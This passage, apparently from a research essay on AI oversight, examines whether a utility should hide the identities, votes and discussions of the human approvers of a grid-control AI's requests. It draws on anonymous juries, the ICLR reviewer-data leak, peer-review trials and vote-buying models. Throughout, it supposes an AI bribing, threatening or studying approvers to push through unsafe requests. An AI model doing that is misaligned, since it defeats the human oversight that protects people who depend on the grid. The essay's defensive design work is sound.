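Peru and Colombia used anonymous judges in the 1990s, when drug traffickers and guerrillas were killing officials. Gauthier describes anonymous Peruvian judges who wore hoods. Colombia hid the identities of judges in special courts for terrorism and drug cases, and could also hide those of prosecutors and witnesses. It is hard to tell how much protection the secrecy itself gave, because both governments were also fighting the groups behind the threats.

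Human rights bodies objected to anonymous judges mainly because nobody outside could check who was judging. The UN Human Rights Committee found in 1997 that Peru's system guaranteed neither independence nor impartiality, since the hidden judges could be active-duty soldiers. Two years later, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of four Chileans whom a Peruvian military court had convicted of treason. The court reasoned that defendants who didn't know their judges' identities couldn't assess whether those judges were competent. Mexico's constitutional reform of September 2024 nevertheless allows the authorities to conceal judges' identities in organized-crime cases.

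King thinks judges should answer to the public, but she defends anonymity for jurors partly because they serve on a single case, without choosing to and without professional training, so it would be unfair to demand the same of them. An engineer who is paid to join the pool of approvers, has expert knowledge and serves several times falls somewhere between a juror and a judge, so her employer can reasonably ask more of her than a court asks of a juror.

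### Objections that depend on a defendant's rights

Some of the objections to anonymous juries disappear when the applicant is an AI, and one of them becomes a reason for secrecy:

- **The presumption of innocence.** A defendant must not lose his freedom because jurors find him frightening. The AI has no comparable claim to authority that it doesn't yet have, and the utility may well want approvers to start out sceptical. They should still judge the request on its merits, because customers lose if they refuse a good one.
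- **Choosing the jury.** Defence lawyers want names so that they can investigate potential jurors and reject some of them. Wertheim (1986), in *Anonymous Juries*, would give lawyers information about jurors in place of their identities. The AI has no right to choose its approvers, but somebody still has to screen them for bias, including bias in the AI's favour.
- **Fitting the case to the jury.** Lawyers build rapport with jurors and choose evidence to suit their beliefs. Mangat notes that software can already search jurors' online profiles and describe their personalities, and that anonymity effectively neutralizes it. In court, this is a cost to the parties. For the grid, it is the purpose of the safeguard, although Mangat offers it as an observation and not as a test.
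- **Open justice.** The public has its own interest in seeing who exercises power and whether they do it fairly. The people who depend on the hospital's electricity have the same interest, whatever rights the AI lacks.

The worry about careless decisions also remains, because it concerns the approvers, not the applicant. If a company asked a regulator to widen its AI's authority, the company might have procedural rights of its own, which would revive some of the other objections.

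### Who keeps the list

Courts can preserve some accountability because an anonymous juror is rarely anonymous to everyone. The payroll clerk needs a list matching numbers to names so that jurors can be paid, though nobody else really does. A court manual that King quotes recommends keeping as few of these lists as possible and recording where each one is and who can see it. In the New York federal court that tried Barnes, not even the judge or the other jurors knew a juror's name.

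Such a list is a sealed register. The grid's auditor could use one to confirm that three people had really decided, that they were qualified and had no conflicts of interest, and that no one had served too often. That would answer much of the complaint against Peru's hidden judges, provided the auditor didn't work for the managers who wanted the request granted. The auditor could also link one approver's decisions over time and notice if she always consents, while the utility prevents the AI from linking them.

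The rules for opening the register matter as much as the register itself. Under King's proposal, a party could learn a juror's name only by showing that the name would probably lead to evidence strong enough to overturn the verdict or disqualify the juror. A 1995 California law requires good cause and gives jurors notice and a chance to object. Both rules protect jurors from people who merely dislike the verdict. But an outsider may be unable to show that a juror took a bribe without knowing who the juror is, and nobody noticed Pape in time. The utility's auditor should therefore inspect some decisions at random instead of waiting for a complaint.

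The register also gives the AI a single target. If an AI can sway any six people, reading the register first raises its chance of winning from 2.4% to 100%. The clerk who keeps the register may be easier to reach than the approvers, and may not realize she is guarding something important.

Splitting the list between two offices would help. One could match names to numbers, and the other could record which numbers sat on which panel. If each office had an independent 5% chance of leaking its half in a given year, the AI would have a 0.25% chance of getting both halves that year. The chances won't be independent if both offices use the same computer network, so it may be better to keep the records on paper in two separate safes.

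### When to release the names

A court can also release the names later. In one case that Mangat describes, the judge lifted the secrecy seven days after the verdict. Releasing the names after the trial protects jurors from influence while it is under way and still lets the public question them afterwards. Linda Lightfoot, who edited a Louisiana newspaper during the Edwards trials, wanted the names for the historical record. She told Gauthier that a juror who won't talk now may want to in four years.

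A seven-day delay would suit approvers badly because the AI will still be making requests after it ends. It could punish an approver who refused, or study her in case she is drawn again. With random draws from a pool of 60, she has a one-in-20 chance of sitting on any later panel. The utility could instead start the delay when she leaves the pool, which would remove the AI's reason to influence her future votes but not the risk of retaliation.

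Partial disclosure is another option, but it works less well in a small pool. One federal court released jurors' surnames, counties and types of job but withheld their first names, exact addresses and employers. In a large county, many people may fit those details. At the utility, a surname would usually be enough to identify an approver, and even "a relay specialist" would narrow the candidates to six.

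## Anonymous reviewers in science

Journals and conferences usually ask a few experts whether a paper is good enough to publish, and they usually keep the experts' names from the authors. These reviewers resemble the grid's approvers more than jurors do. They are specialists from a fairly small field, they explain their judgments in writing, and an author they turn down can revise the paper and try again. Journals have also run randomized trials in which some reviewers signed their reviews. These trials are a better test than the jury evidence of whether anonymity makes people careless.

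### Who is hidden from whom

*Open versus blind peer review* defines single-blind review as review in which the reviewers know the authors' identities but the authors don't know the reviewers'. In double-blind review neither side knows the other's identity, and in open review both sides do. A conference can decide separately whether a paper's reviewers see one another's names.

Hiding approvers from an AI corresponds to hiding reviewers from authors, not hiding authors from reviewers. Hiding authors is meant to stop reviewers from favouring famous names, and the grid equivalent would be not telling the panel which AI made the request. A finding that double-blind review is fairer than single-blind review is therefore no evidence for the safeguard, because authors don't know their reviewers under either system.

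### The leak at ICLR

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major AI conference, reviews papers on a website called OpenReview. Reviewers score each paper, the authors reply, and a discussion follows. An area chair then weighs all of this and writes an overall assessment. The authors don't know who the reviewers or the area chair are.

On the morning of 27 November 2025, the organizers learned of a bug in OpenReview that exposed these names. OpenReview fixed it within about an hour, but an hour after that the organizers heard that a data set covering 10,000 submissions was already circulating. ICLR puts the total at over 10,000 papers, or 45% of the conference. The organizers asked websites to take the data down, and it took until 1 December to disable all the public copies they knew of. Early on 28 November, they also found that somebody had identified the reviewers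 in comments on 600 papers.

Reviewers came under pressure almost immediately. The organizers heard of possible attempts at collusion between authors and reviewers, and their investigation also found that third parties had harassed and intimidated several reviewers and offered them bribes. ICLR later wrote in a retrospective that reviewers had felt pressured to change their scores, and that many of the cases it investigated came from outside the ICLR community.

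### Repairing a review after a leak

The organizers considered starting again with new reviewers and area chairs, but decided this would create too much work and disrupt other conferences. They made three smaller fixes instead.

They began by freezing the discussion, so that reviewers could no longer edit their reviews. After that, bribes and threats could not change a review, and the only remaining motive for targeting a reviewer was revenge. Freezing makes sense only if reviewers have already written down most of what they know. The freeze also hurt some honest authors, because a reviewer convinced by their reply could no longer raise the score.

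The organizers then restored every review to its text and score at the start of the discussion period. This repair requires an untouched copy and a reliable date for when the breach began. ICLR said there were reports that people might have been exploiting the bug since 11 November, more than two weeks before the organizers heard of it. According to the retrospective, the bug appeared when authors began replying, three weeks before the mass download. If it had appeared earlier, the restored reviews could have been tainted too.

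Finally, the organizers gave each paper a new area chair, so that anyone who wanted to influence the decision would no longer know whom to approach. The new chairs had to judge from the written record how the discussion would probably have ended. The organizers grouped them in threes to consult on difficult cases and gave them until 6 January. A conference can reassign papers this way only if it has enough other qualified chairs and can keep the new assignments secret.

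A utility could copy these repairs after a leak from its panel only if it had prepared for them. Before the panel questions the AI, each approver could file a first opinion on a system that the AI can't reach. The utility could then restore those opinions after a leak. Replacing exposed approvers would be harder than replacing reviewers at a large conference. If a leak exposed three of the six relay specialists, the replacements would have to come from the other three, and the AI could easily guess that.

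ACL Rolling Review's *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025) describes a milder case of the same breach. ARR handles reviewing for conferences on language processing, and nearly all of its reviews were final when the bug was discovered. It found nine papers for which the bug had exposed an area chair or senior area chair, and replaced those chairs. It had no evidence that the papers' authors had looked up the chairs, but it wanted to protect the chairs from retaliation and the decisions from influence. It also promised new reviewers for resubmitted papers if the earlier reviewers' names had leaked. If the grid has a rule that sends a repeated request back to the panel that refused it, that rule would need the same exception for panels whose members' names have leaked.

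Other conferences relied on punishment. NeurIPS's *Reaffirming our Code of Conduct* warned that anyone who used the names to harass or retaliate could be removed from the conference, banned and reported to their institution. ICLR banned the person who had spread the names and rejected the papers of people who tried to collude. These penalties matter to researchers who want to publish, but much less to the outsiders responsible for many of the reported cases.

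An ordinary software fault exposed the names, and no confidentiality rule could have prevented it. ICML, another large AI conference, responded by doubling its donation to OpenReview, partly to pay for better security audits. HotCRP, a rival review platform, also had a breach, for which its developer apologized in *Security notice 202601* (Kohler, 2026). A utility that hides its approvers also has to pay for similar security maintenance.

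### How much pressure had anonymity prevented?

The leak supports the part of premise 1 about pressure more strongly than the attack on the matplotlib maintainer does, since that attack had a single target. Within days of the names getting out, several reviewers received threats or bribes. They were deciding only on an academic paper, and an AI seeking control of power lines might have far more at stake.

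Anonymity may not have been holding back all of this pressure, though. The organizers didn't publish the number of bribes or threats, so nobody can calculate how many exposed reviewers faced one. There is also no comparable count from before the leak, when some authors may have guessed who their reviewers were and quietly approached them. After the leak, the organizers were asking people to report misconduct, which would have increased reports even if misconduct had stayed the same.

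The sudden leak at ICLR also differs from a policy of naming reviewers. It attracted publicity and left a short period when scores could still change. Reviewers who have agreed to be named know what to expect, and some may decline the riskier papers. So the pressure on reviewers at ICLR could have been higher or lower than it would be under routine openness.

The organizers' evidence that their repairs worked is limited too. ICLR found that the overall relationship between reviewers' opinions and acceptances was similar to earlier years. But it made 13,763 decisions, so 100 corrupt acceptances would have been only 0.7% of them. The comparison can rule out widespread distortion but not a few dozen successful bribes.

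### Do reviewers work harder when they sign?

The medical journal BMJ tested this directly in *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews* (van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues, 1999). The journal sent each paper to two reviewers. It asked one of them, chosen at random, for permission to reveal their name to the authors, and kept the other anonymous. Two editors who didn't know which reviewer had agreed to be named then rated each review from 1 to 5 on seven criteria, including whether the reviewer had examined the paper's methods and backed up their comments.

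On the 113 papers with complete ratings, anonymous reviewers averaged 3.06 and named reviewers 3.09. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.19 to 0.12. The editors had decided in advance that a difference of 0.4 would matter to them, so the trial more or less ruled out an important effect.

Later trials made similar comparisons between reviewers. In every row of the table but the last, "more exposed" means that the reviewers were named to the authors. In the last row, all the reviewers signed their reviews, and the more exposed ones knew that the BMJ might also post their reviews online.

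| Trial | Quality, less exposed | Quality, more exposed | Recommendations, less exposed and more exposed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BMJ, published 1999 | 3.06 | 3.09 | 51% and 56% for publication |
| Psychiatry journal | 3.14 | 3.35 | 33% and 18% for rejection |
| Danish medical journal | 3.28 | 3.34 | 15% and 2.5% for outright rejection |
| BMJ, published 2010 | 3.36 | 3.40 | 57% and 62% for acceptance |

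The more exposed reviewers scored slightly higher every time, but only the psychiatry journal's difference was statistically significant. That difference was 0.21, about half the size the BMJ's editors considered important. *The academic impact of Open Science*, which reviews this literature, likewise describes the effects of naming reviewers on quality as neutral to positive.

Exposure did seem to make reviewers take more time. In the last trial, *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers* (van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans, 2010), people whose reviews might go online spent 182 minutes on them, compared with 157 minutes for the others. At the psychiatry journal, named reviewers reported spending about two hours and unnamed ones about an hour and 40 minutes. Named reviewers there were also more courteous, scoring 4.51 out of 5 for tone against 4.27, though both groups were mostly polite.

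Van Rooyen and colleagues point out that an editor can give a high score to a review that contains mistakes. This makes these ratings a weaker guide to how approvers would perform, because an approver's main job is to find the fault in a request, and a well-argued approval of an unsafe plan is worthless. Van Rooyen and colleagues also cite an experiment that tested this ability more directly. Researchers inserted weaknesses into a paper and had 221 reviewers comment on it. Reviewers who had to reveal their names were no better at finding the errors than those who stayed anonymous.

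These trials give little support to the fear that anonymity makes experts careless. They are better evidence than the mock-jury experiment because the reviewers were experts doing their normal work. But they support only a limited kind of anonymity, since the editor who chose each anonymous reviewer knew who it was and would remember a lazy report. The equivalent for the grid is a panel hidden from the AI but known to an auditor through the sealed register. The trials don't show how people would work if nobody could identify them.

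### Named reviewers are kinder

In all four trials, the more exposed reviewers were more favourable to the authors. The two BMJ differences could easily be due to chance, but the psychiatry journal's was statistically significant. Named reviewers at the Danish journal rejected far fewer papers outright, though the average recommendation didn't differ significantly. That journal draws on a small professional community in which reviewers often know the authors, as the grid's engineers know the people who run the AI.

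The mock-jury result left it unclear whether anonymity would make approvers refuse more or consent more. Peer review is a closer comparison and suggests they would refuse more, probably because refusals offend applicants. A shift of 15 percentage points, as at the psychiatry journal, would make a large difference to a panel, as the earlier calculation for careless approvers showed. But no trial checked whether the extra rejections were correct. Anonymous reviewers may have been more honest about bad papers or harsher on good ones.

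Anonymity also makes it easier to find reviewers. In the 1999 BMJ trial, 23% of those asked to review anonymously declined, compared with 35% of those asked to be named. If engineers behaved the same way, inviting 60 of them would give the utility 46 hidden approvers or 39 named ones. The difference in the trial was barely significant (confidence interval 0.2 to 24 percentage points), and two earlier trials had found no significant effect on refusals. In the 2010 trial, 55% of the people approached declined, but they did so before knowing whether their own review might go online, so there is no comparison group for refusals.

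These refusals also make the findings on quality harder to interpret. Only people willing to sign could take part in the 2010 trial, and they may be unusually careful whether or not anyone publishes their reviews. At the psychiatry journal, reviewers who refused to join the trial wrote worse reviews than either group in it, with an average score of 2.78.

Letting each approver choose whether to sign would be a mistake. *The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior* describes a pilot at five journals that let reviewers decide, after writing a review, whether to publish their name with it. Only 8.1% did, and their recommendations were much more positive than those of other reviewers. If approvers behaved the same way, most signatures would come from people who had consented, and the AI could treat a missing signature as a hint of refusal.

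### Hiding reviewers from one another

The utility might also hide approvers from one another. Rastogi, Song and colleagues (2024), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other*, tested how this affected discussion at a 2022 AI conference. They randomly divided 701 papers and their reviewers into two groups. Only reviewers in the first group saw the names of the others reviewing the same paper. In both groups, the papers' authors saw no reviewers' names, and the senior reviewer in charge of each paper saw all of them.

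Hiding the names slightly increased discussion, from 0.46 to 0.53 posts per reviewer for each paper (*p* = 0.051, just short of the usual threshold for significance). The increase came mostly from senior researchers, who went from 0.40 to 0.49. Junior researchers' rate hardly changed, at 0.57 posts with names and 0.58 without, though one might expect them to speak up more when anonymous. This surprised Rastogi and colleagues, who didn't explain it.

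Senior reviewers had less influence when reviewers didn't know one another's names. On papers with both junior and senior reviewers, the final decision was closest to a senior reviewer's initial score 50% of the time when names were visible and 40% when they were hidden. It was closest to a junior reviewer's score 25% of the time with names and 29% without, and the rest were ties. The acceptance rate was about 36% in both groups. Reducing senior reviewers' influence is useful if people defer to rank, but harmful if senior reviewers are usually right. The trial can't show which was the case, because nobody knows which papers deserved acceptance.

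Politeness didn't change, based on a language model's scores for every post. Reviewers also didn't report feeling more comfortable disagreeing when they were anonymous, although only about a quarter of them answered the survey.

The trial supports hiding approvers from one another if they already discuss requests in writing. It doesn't measure what a panel would lose by giving up meetings, because both groups used a typed forum.

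When the survey asked about dishonesty, 12 of 167 respondents said they had seen dishonest behaviour that resulted from reviewers knowing one another's names, nearly all of it at other conferences. Some described a reviewer who had an undisclosed connection to the authors and told them who the other reviewers were. The authors then pressed those reviewers for a good review.

The same thing could happen on the grid panel. Suppose one of the three approvers works for the AI, and it can sway five more people. If she knows the other two approvers, she can name them, and the AI needs to sway only one of them to win. If she doesn't, the AI has to pick five of the remaining 59 people, with about a 16% chance of including at least one of the other two. Hiding approvers from one another therefore protects the panel even when hiding them from the AI has failed. One survey respondent warned, however,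 that a corrupt reviewer may find it easier to manipulate an anonymous discussion.

### Randomizing who reviews what

Even if no list leaks, an outsider may be able to work out who reviewed a paper from how the conference chose its reviewers. Many conferences give each pair of reviewer and paper a similarity score, based on things like the reviewer's past publications, and a computer finds the assignment with the highest total score. The same scores always produce the same assignment, so anyone with the scores and the program can reconstruct it. Similarly, if a utility always picked its three best-qualified engineers for its panel, any AI with access to their qualifications could identify them.

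Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, solve this by limiting the probability that any particular reviewer gets any particular paper. Let *Sᵣₚ* be the similarity between reviewer *r* and paper *p*, let *Fᵣₚ* be the probability that *r* reviews *p*, and let *q* be the limit. The program chooses the probabilities that maximize

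Σ *Sᵣₚ* *Fᵣₚ*, with *Fᵣₚ* ≤ *q* for every pair,

while giving every paper enough reviewers and no reviewer too many papers. It then draws an actual assignment at random in line with these probabilities. Someone who has all the scores and the program can recover only the probabilities, so they can never be more than *q* certain that a given person reviewed a given paper.

The drawback is that some papers go to less suitable reviewers. With data from ICLR 2018, a limit of 50% kept 90.8% of the highest possible total similarity. But similarity is only an estimate of expertise, and the figure doesn't measure how much worse the reviews would be.

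The cost could be much higher for a small pool. Suppose the six relay specialists each have a score of 1 for the grid AI's request, and the other 54 engineers have a score of 0.6. The AI knows the scores and can sway any three people:

| Limit on any one person's chance of serving | Average number of specialists on the panel | Share of the best total score | AI's chance of holding two of the three seats |
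| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% (always the same three specialists) | 3 | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 3 | 100% | 50% |
| 25% | 1.5 | 80% | 10% |
| 5% (everyone equally likely) | 0.3 | 64% | 0.5% |

A limit of 50% doesn't reduce the panel's expertise, because the utility can draw the panel from all six specialists instead of always using the same three. A lower limit would give some seats to people who know less about relays. At 5%, most panels would have no specialist, which would be reckless for a request that depends on relays. About 25% looks like a reasonable compromise if the utility also guarantees at least one specialist on each panel. If it trained six more specialists, it could meet the 25% limit without losing any expertise, because it could draw every panel from the 12.

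The limit holds whatever the scores are, even if an applicant has influenced them. The grid AI could fill its request with terms that make one engineer look like the obvious choice, but it couldn't raise her chance of serving above *q*. The limit also applies to a corrupt reviewer who tries to get assigned a friend's paper. Jecmen and colleagues note that authors have invented fake reviewers for this purpose, and investigations at several AI conferences in 2024 and 2025 uncovered 94 reviewer profiles with fake identities. A utility that knows its 60 engineers personally is less exposed to fake identities than a conference that recruits thousands of strangers online.

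Even with a limit on each person's chance of being assigned, two dishonest allies can land on the same panel and outvote an honest third member. The program can also limit the chance that a given pair serves together, but finding the best assignment under arbitrary pair limits is computationally intractable. It is manageable if the organizers divide reviewers into groups and never put two people from the same group on one paper. The utility could use work teams as the groups, so that no two approvers on a panel share a manager.

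Randomization protects only against someone deducing reviewers' identities from the selection process. It would have made no difference to the leak at ICLR, because the bug exposed the actual assignments.

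## Keeping votes and reasons confidential

Even if the AI never learns who sat on a panel, it learns something from whatever the panel releases about its decision. The utility could release only the result, or add the vote count, each member's vote, the grounds for the decision, or a record of the whole discussion. Each addition helps honest people check the decision but also helps the AI prepare its next request.

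### How much a decision can reveal

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A message that can take *n* forms carries at most log₂ *n* bits, which puts a ceiling on what the AI can learn from a panel of three:

| What the panel releases | Possible forms | Most it can reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The result | 2 | 1 bit |
| The vote count | 4 | 2 bits |
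| Each member's vote | 8 | 3 bits |
| One ground from a list of eight | 8 | 3 bits |
| A 200-word explanation | Very many | Roughly 1,000 bits |
| A transcript of an hour's discussion | Very many | Roughly 45,000 bits |

The last two rows assume one bit per letter, a common rough estimate for English text.

The AI needs 5.9 bits to pick out one approver from a pool of 60. A ground from a list of eight could narrow the anonymity set for one seat to seven or eight people at best. It will usually narrow the set much less, because most of the information concerns the request and not the approver. The AI also learns little from an answer it expected. If it was 90% sure of a refusal, the answer gives it only 0.47 bits on average.

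These ceilings hold only if nothing else about the answer varies. If the panel can reply on any of eight days, its choice of day can carry another 3 bits, so the utility should send every answer on a fixed date and in a fixed format.

How much harm the bits do depends on what they reveal as well as how many there are. If the eight grounds name kinds of fault, the AI learns what to repair. If they instead grade how far the evidence fell short, a single refusal can narrow down a panel's threshold as much as three yes-or-no answers.

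### Paying only for decisive votes

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2000) provides the strongest argument for hiding individual votes. It shows how an outsider can capture a committee at almost no cost. Suppose the grid AI files an unsafe request that two of three approvers must consent to, and each approver would need $50,000 to make up for seeing it granted. The AI promises each approver $51,000 if she and exactly one other approver vote yes, and nothing otherwise.

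An approver then faces these outcomes:

| The other two approvers | If she votes no | If she votes yes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both vote no | $0 | $0 |
| One votes yes | $0 | $1,000 gain |
| Both vote yes | $50,000 loss | $50,000 loss |

Voting yes is never worse for her and is sometimes better. The same is true for the other two, so all three vote yes. No single vote is decisive, so the AI keeps its promises without paying anything. If one approver had decided alone, the AI would have had to pay more than $50,000.

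The scheme also works for larger panels, under any rule short of unanimity. Meeting beforehand and promising one another to vote no doesn't help the approvers, because each still does at least as well by voting yes. The AI can add a small payment for yes votes that aren't decisive, which makes voting yes strictly better for each approver.

The scheme fails when approval must be unanimous, because every yes vote is decisive and the AI has to pay for all of them. The earlier bribery calculations, in which five named approvers could resist a bribe that one could not, mostly assumed unanimity. The grid requires only two of three approvals, so it lacks this protection.

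Dal Bó also considers letting approvers vote secretly, after they hear the offers, on whether to require unanimity. If all three must agree to the change, the AI can block it and win for about $50,000. If two are enough, winning costs $100,000, and if any one approver can demand unanimity, it costs $150,000. But under the last version, a single overcautious approver could veto sound requests.

### What closed voting prevents

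Under *closed voting*, outsiders learn the result but not how each member voted. The AI can't tell whose vote was decisive, so it can only promise to pay approvers if the panel grants the request. To be sure of winning, it has to promise two approvers slightly more than $50,000 each.

This is much better than letting the AI capture the vote for free, but it only defeats the sophisticated offer. An AI that simply paid for yes votes it could see would also need about $100,000 to be certain of winning. If approval is worth more than that to the AI, closed voting won't stop it from paying.

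Publishing the count as well does little damage in this model if the panel has three members, since Dal Bó proves that the AI still can't capture it for free. For panels of five or more, he constructs a scheme promising small sums at each losing count, so that somebody always gains by switching their vote. The scheme would be hard to use in practice because every member would have to know all the offers and work out a complicated game.

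Publishing the count is more dangerous if an approver can prove how she voted. If the published result is 2–1 in favour, a photograph of her yes vote would show that it was decisive, and the AI could use its original offer again. The voting system should therefore give approvers no receipt.

Dal Bó's result is a theorem about people who care only about money and the outcome, believe the briber and calculate carefully. Many engineers would feel ashamed to approve an unsafe plan even if their vote changed nothing. Dal Bó adds this possibility as a cost of *η* for voting yes, which can also stand for losing one's job. If *θ* is the approver's loss when the request succeeds, the price of capture under open voting becomes the smaller of

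2(*η* + *θ*) and 3*η*.

Under closed voting, the employer can't tell who voted for a bad request and replaces the whole panel, so the price is 2(*η* + *θ*). With *θ* at $50,000 and *η* at $20,000, open voting costs the AI $60,000 and closed voting $140,000. Once *η* reaches $100,000, the price is the same under both. Open voting then has the advantage of letting the employer dismiss only the members who voted badly.

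A sealed register could combine the two. Suppose the auditor sees every vote but the AI sees only the result. An approver who supports a bad request then risks her job even if her vote doesn't change the result, and the AI can't pay her for the vote itself. In this model, no single promise makes voting yes her better choice for every way the others might vote. The AI could still win with a large enough promise if two approvers each expected the other to vote yes.

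### Why a larger panel needs closed votes

Grüner and Felgenhauer (2003), in *Committees and special interests*, point to a simpler weakness of open voting: it makes members of larger committees cheaper to bribe. Under open voting, a member who sells her vote is paid whether or not it is decisive, but she harms the decision only if it is, which is less likely in a larger committee. Under closed voting, she gains and loses only when her vote is decisive, so adding members doesn't lower her price.

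For the grid, suppose each approver thinks that the AI has approached only her and that each of the others has a 10% chance of voting for the unsafe request by mistake. She still loses $50,000 if the request succeeds.

| Panel | Chance that her vote decides | Her price, open voting | Price of a majority, open voting | Price of a majority, closed voting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 members | 18% | $9,000 | $18,000 | $100,000 |
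| 5 members | 4.9% | $2,430 | $7,290 | $150,000 |
| 7 members | 1.5% | $730 | $2,900 | $200,000 |

The prices under open voting are lower than Dal Bó's because he asks what would make a yes vote worthwhile whatever the other approvers do, while the approvers here rely on the others to refuse. Expanding the panel from three to seven cuts the price of buying it to a sixth if the AI can see the votes, and doubles the price if it can't. Open voting could therefore remove the advantage that a panel of seven appeared to have against repeated requests.

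The later journal version, *Committees and Special Interests* (Felgenhauer and Grüner, 2008), finds that hiding votes can also reduce bias when interest groups push for opposite outcomes. When only one side applies pressure, more able committee members don't always make better decisions. The grid may well be a case of one-sided pressure, since nobody has an equally strong motive to lobby against the AI's request.

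### What closed voting does to judgment

Hiding votes can also make honest approvers decide worse. *Decision making in committees* (Levy, 2007) models members who want to look competent. If outsiders see only the group's decision, they judge each member by it, and members go along with existing biases. For example, when a reform needs a supermajority, members vote against it more often, which makes it even harder to pass. This bias disappears when outsiders can see individual votes. But Levy also finds that closed voting with the right voting rule can produce better decisions than open voting. If the AI can resubmit a request, a bias towards refusal is usually safer than one towards approval.

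Name-Correa and Yildirim (2019) conclude in *Social pressure, transparency, and voting in committees* that fear of blame can improve a group's decision, even though each member would rather not face it. They recommend open voting when members fear blame too little and secret voting when members fear it too much. Open voting is especially useful if the members or the rules lean too far against a proposal, because the pressure then offsets that bias. An AI that publishes personal attacks on people who refuse it would probably make a panel fear blame too much. A panel that nobody questions might fear it too little, which is another reason to let an auditor see the votes.

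*Public versus Secret Voting in Committees* (Mattozzi and Nakaguma, 2022) tested some of these effects on 216 students at the University of Bologna. In each round, groups of three had to identify a hidden colour, blue or yellow. Each person had a 50% chance of learning the right answer and otherwise learned nothing. They could vote for either colour or abstain, and everyone earned 10 points if the group was right.

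Each person also had a randomly assigned favourite colour and earned extra points if the group picked it, whether or not it was correct. This personal stake was 1 point in some sessions and 14 in others. Anyone who voted for the right colour also earned a personal reward for competence, which was 9 points in the "public" sessions and 1 point in the "secret" ones, since a good vote does more for a person's reputation when others can see it.

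| Personal stake | Correct decisions, secret | Correct decisions, public | Last five rounds, secret | Last five rounds, public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 point | 85% | 84% | 89% | 77% |
| 14 points | 66% | 78% | 65% | 83% |

When the stake was small, secrecy helped people who didn't know the answer to abstain. About 50% of them did so in the secret sessions, compared with 22% in the public ones. Groups in the secret sessions didn't make better decisions overall than those in the public ones, but they did significantly better in the last five rounds, once people had gained experience.

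When the stake was large, informed people voted more honestly in public than in secret. When the right answer conflicted with their favourite colour, 79% voted for the right answer in the public sessions and 41% in the secret ones. In an earlier version with no competence reward in the secret sessions, 22% voted for the right answer in secret. Even a 1-point reward seems to have made a considerable difference, although the two versions also differed in other ways.

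These results suggest that approvers who have little to gain from the outcome should cast closed votes, while an auditor should be able to see the votes of approvers whose bonuses depend on how much work the AI does. An approver who doesn't understand a relay question should be free to abstain without the auditor counting it against her.

However, the experiment is limited evidence about secrecy because it used points as a stand-in for reputation and didn't vary who could see the votes. The points also rewarded people for being right, which requires someone to find out the right answer. If the grid panel refuses a request, people may never learn whether it was safe.

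### Secret discussions and the Tanner case

American jurors deliberate in private so that they can speak frankly and return an unpopular verdict without the losing side questioning them about it afterwards. The Supreme Court's 1987 decision in *Tanner v. United States* showed the drawback of this protection. After a conviction for mail fraud, defence lawyers learned that seven jurors had been drinking during lunch breaks. Four of them had shared between one and three pitchers of beer on various days, and the foreperson had drunk a litre of wine on each of three occasions. One juror said that he and three others had regularly smoked marijuana during the trial and that he had seen two jurors use cocaine, while another juror had described himself as "flying".

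The Court ruled 5–4 that the lower courts were right not to hold a hearing on this. A federal rule of evidence prevents jurors from testifying about their deliberations to overturn a verdict, and the majority treated jurors' drinking and drug use as an internal matter covered by that rule. The rule lets jurors testify about improper outside influence, such as a bribe.

That exception would cover an AI that threatened an approver, but not a panel that approved a request without reading it. The utility has less reason than a court to accept this gap, because reopening a grant doesn't put anyone through a second trial and an auditor can listen to a recording without publishing it. Approvers may still speak less freely if they know they are being recorded.

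### When the Federal Reserve's members learned about the transcripts

An accident at the US Federal Reserve provides unusually good evidence on this. Since the 1970s, staff had taped meetings of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates, to prepare the minutes. Members thought the tapes were then erased, but in October 1993 most of them learned that staff had kept written transcripts. Under pressure from Congress, the Fed agreed to publish the existing transcripts after a five-year delay, and later extended this to all future meetings.

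Alan Greenspan, the chairman, had warned that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) compared what the 19 members then on the committee said in the four years before and the four years after the discovery. It analysed two parts of each meeting separately. In one, members presented their prepared views of the economy. In the other, they discussed what to do about interest rates and had to respond to Greenspan's proposal.

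| Change per member after the discovery | Prepared views on the economy | Discussion of interest rates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Words | +9.5% (borderline significance) | +30% |
| Separate statements | No significant change | −16% |
| Questions | No significant change | −29% |
| Numbers mentioned | +53% | +45% |

Fed committee members made longer speeches with more figures, asked fewer questions, and discussed interest rates less conversationally. The drop in questions matters for approvers because a panel finds faults by asking questions. But the Fed also began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993, which may have removed some short interjections, and the economy and the style of economic debate were changing too.

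Hansen and colleagues also compared newer members with more experienced ones, because events that affected everybody can't explain a difference between the two groups. Newer members have more to gain from impressing outsiders. After the discovery, they used more figures and covered more topics when presenting their prepared views. When discussing interest rates, they spoke up less often, covered fewer topics and used less dissenting language. Publication seems to have made them prepare better and conform more.

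The newer members nevertheless gained influence over which topics their colleagues, particularly Greenspan, discussed. Hansen and colleagues conclude that better preparation helped at least as much as conformity hurt. That is plausible, but influence over topics measures quality only indirectly, and the study doesn't establish that interest-rate decisions improved.

A laboratory experiment found harm more clearly. *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* (Fehrler and Hughes, 2018) reports that transparency made committees worse at combining what their members knew, both in discussion and in voting. Errors are easy to count in a laboratory because the right answer is known, but the committee members aren't experts with careers at stake. I would rely more on the Fed study for how experts talk and more on the experiment for whether openness can cause mistakes.

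Neither study tested a recording that only an auditor can hear. The Fed's members already knew about the tapes before 1993, and their discussions changed when they learned that the public would read the transcripts, even with a five-year delay. A recording for internal use may therefore do less damage. The utility could let the auditor routinely read the opinions that approvers write before they meet, since scrutiny seems to improve preparation. It could keep the recording of the discussion sealed unless the auditor has a specific reason to open it.

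### Reasons that allow repair without teaching persuasion

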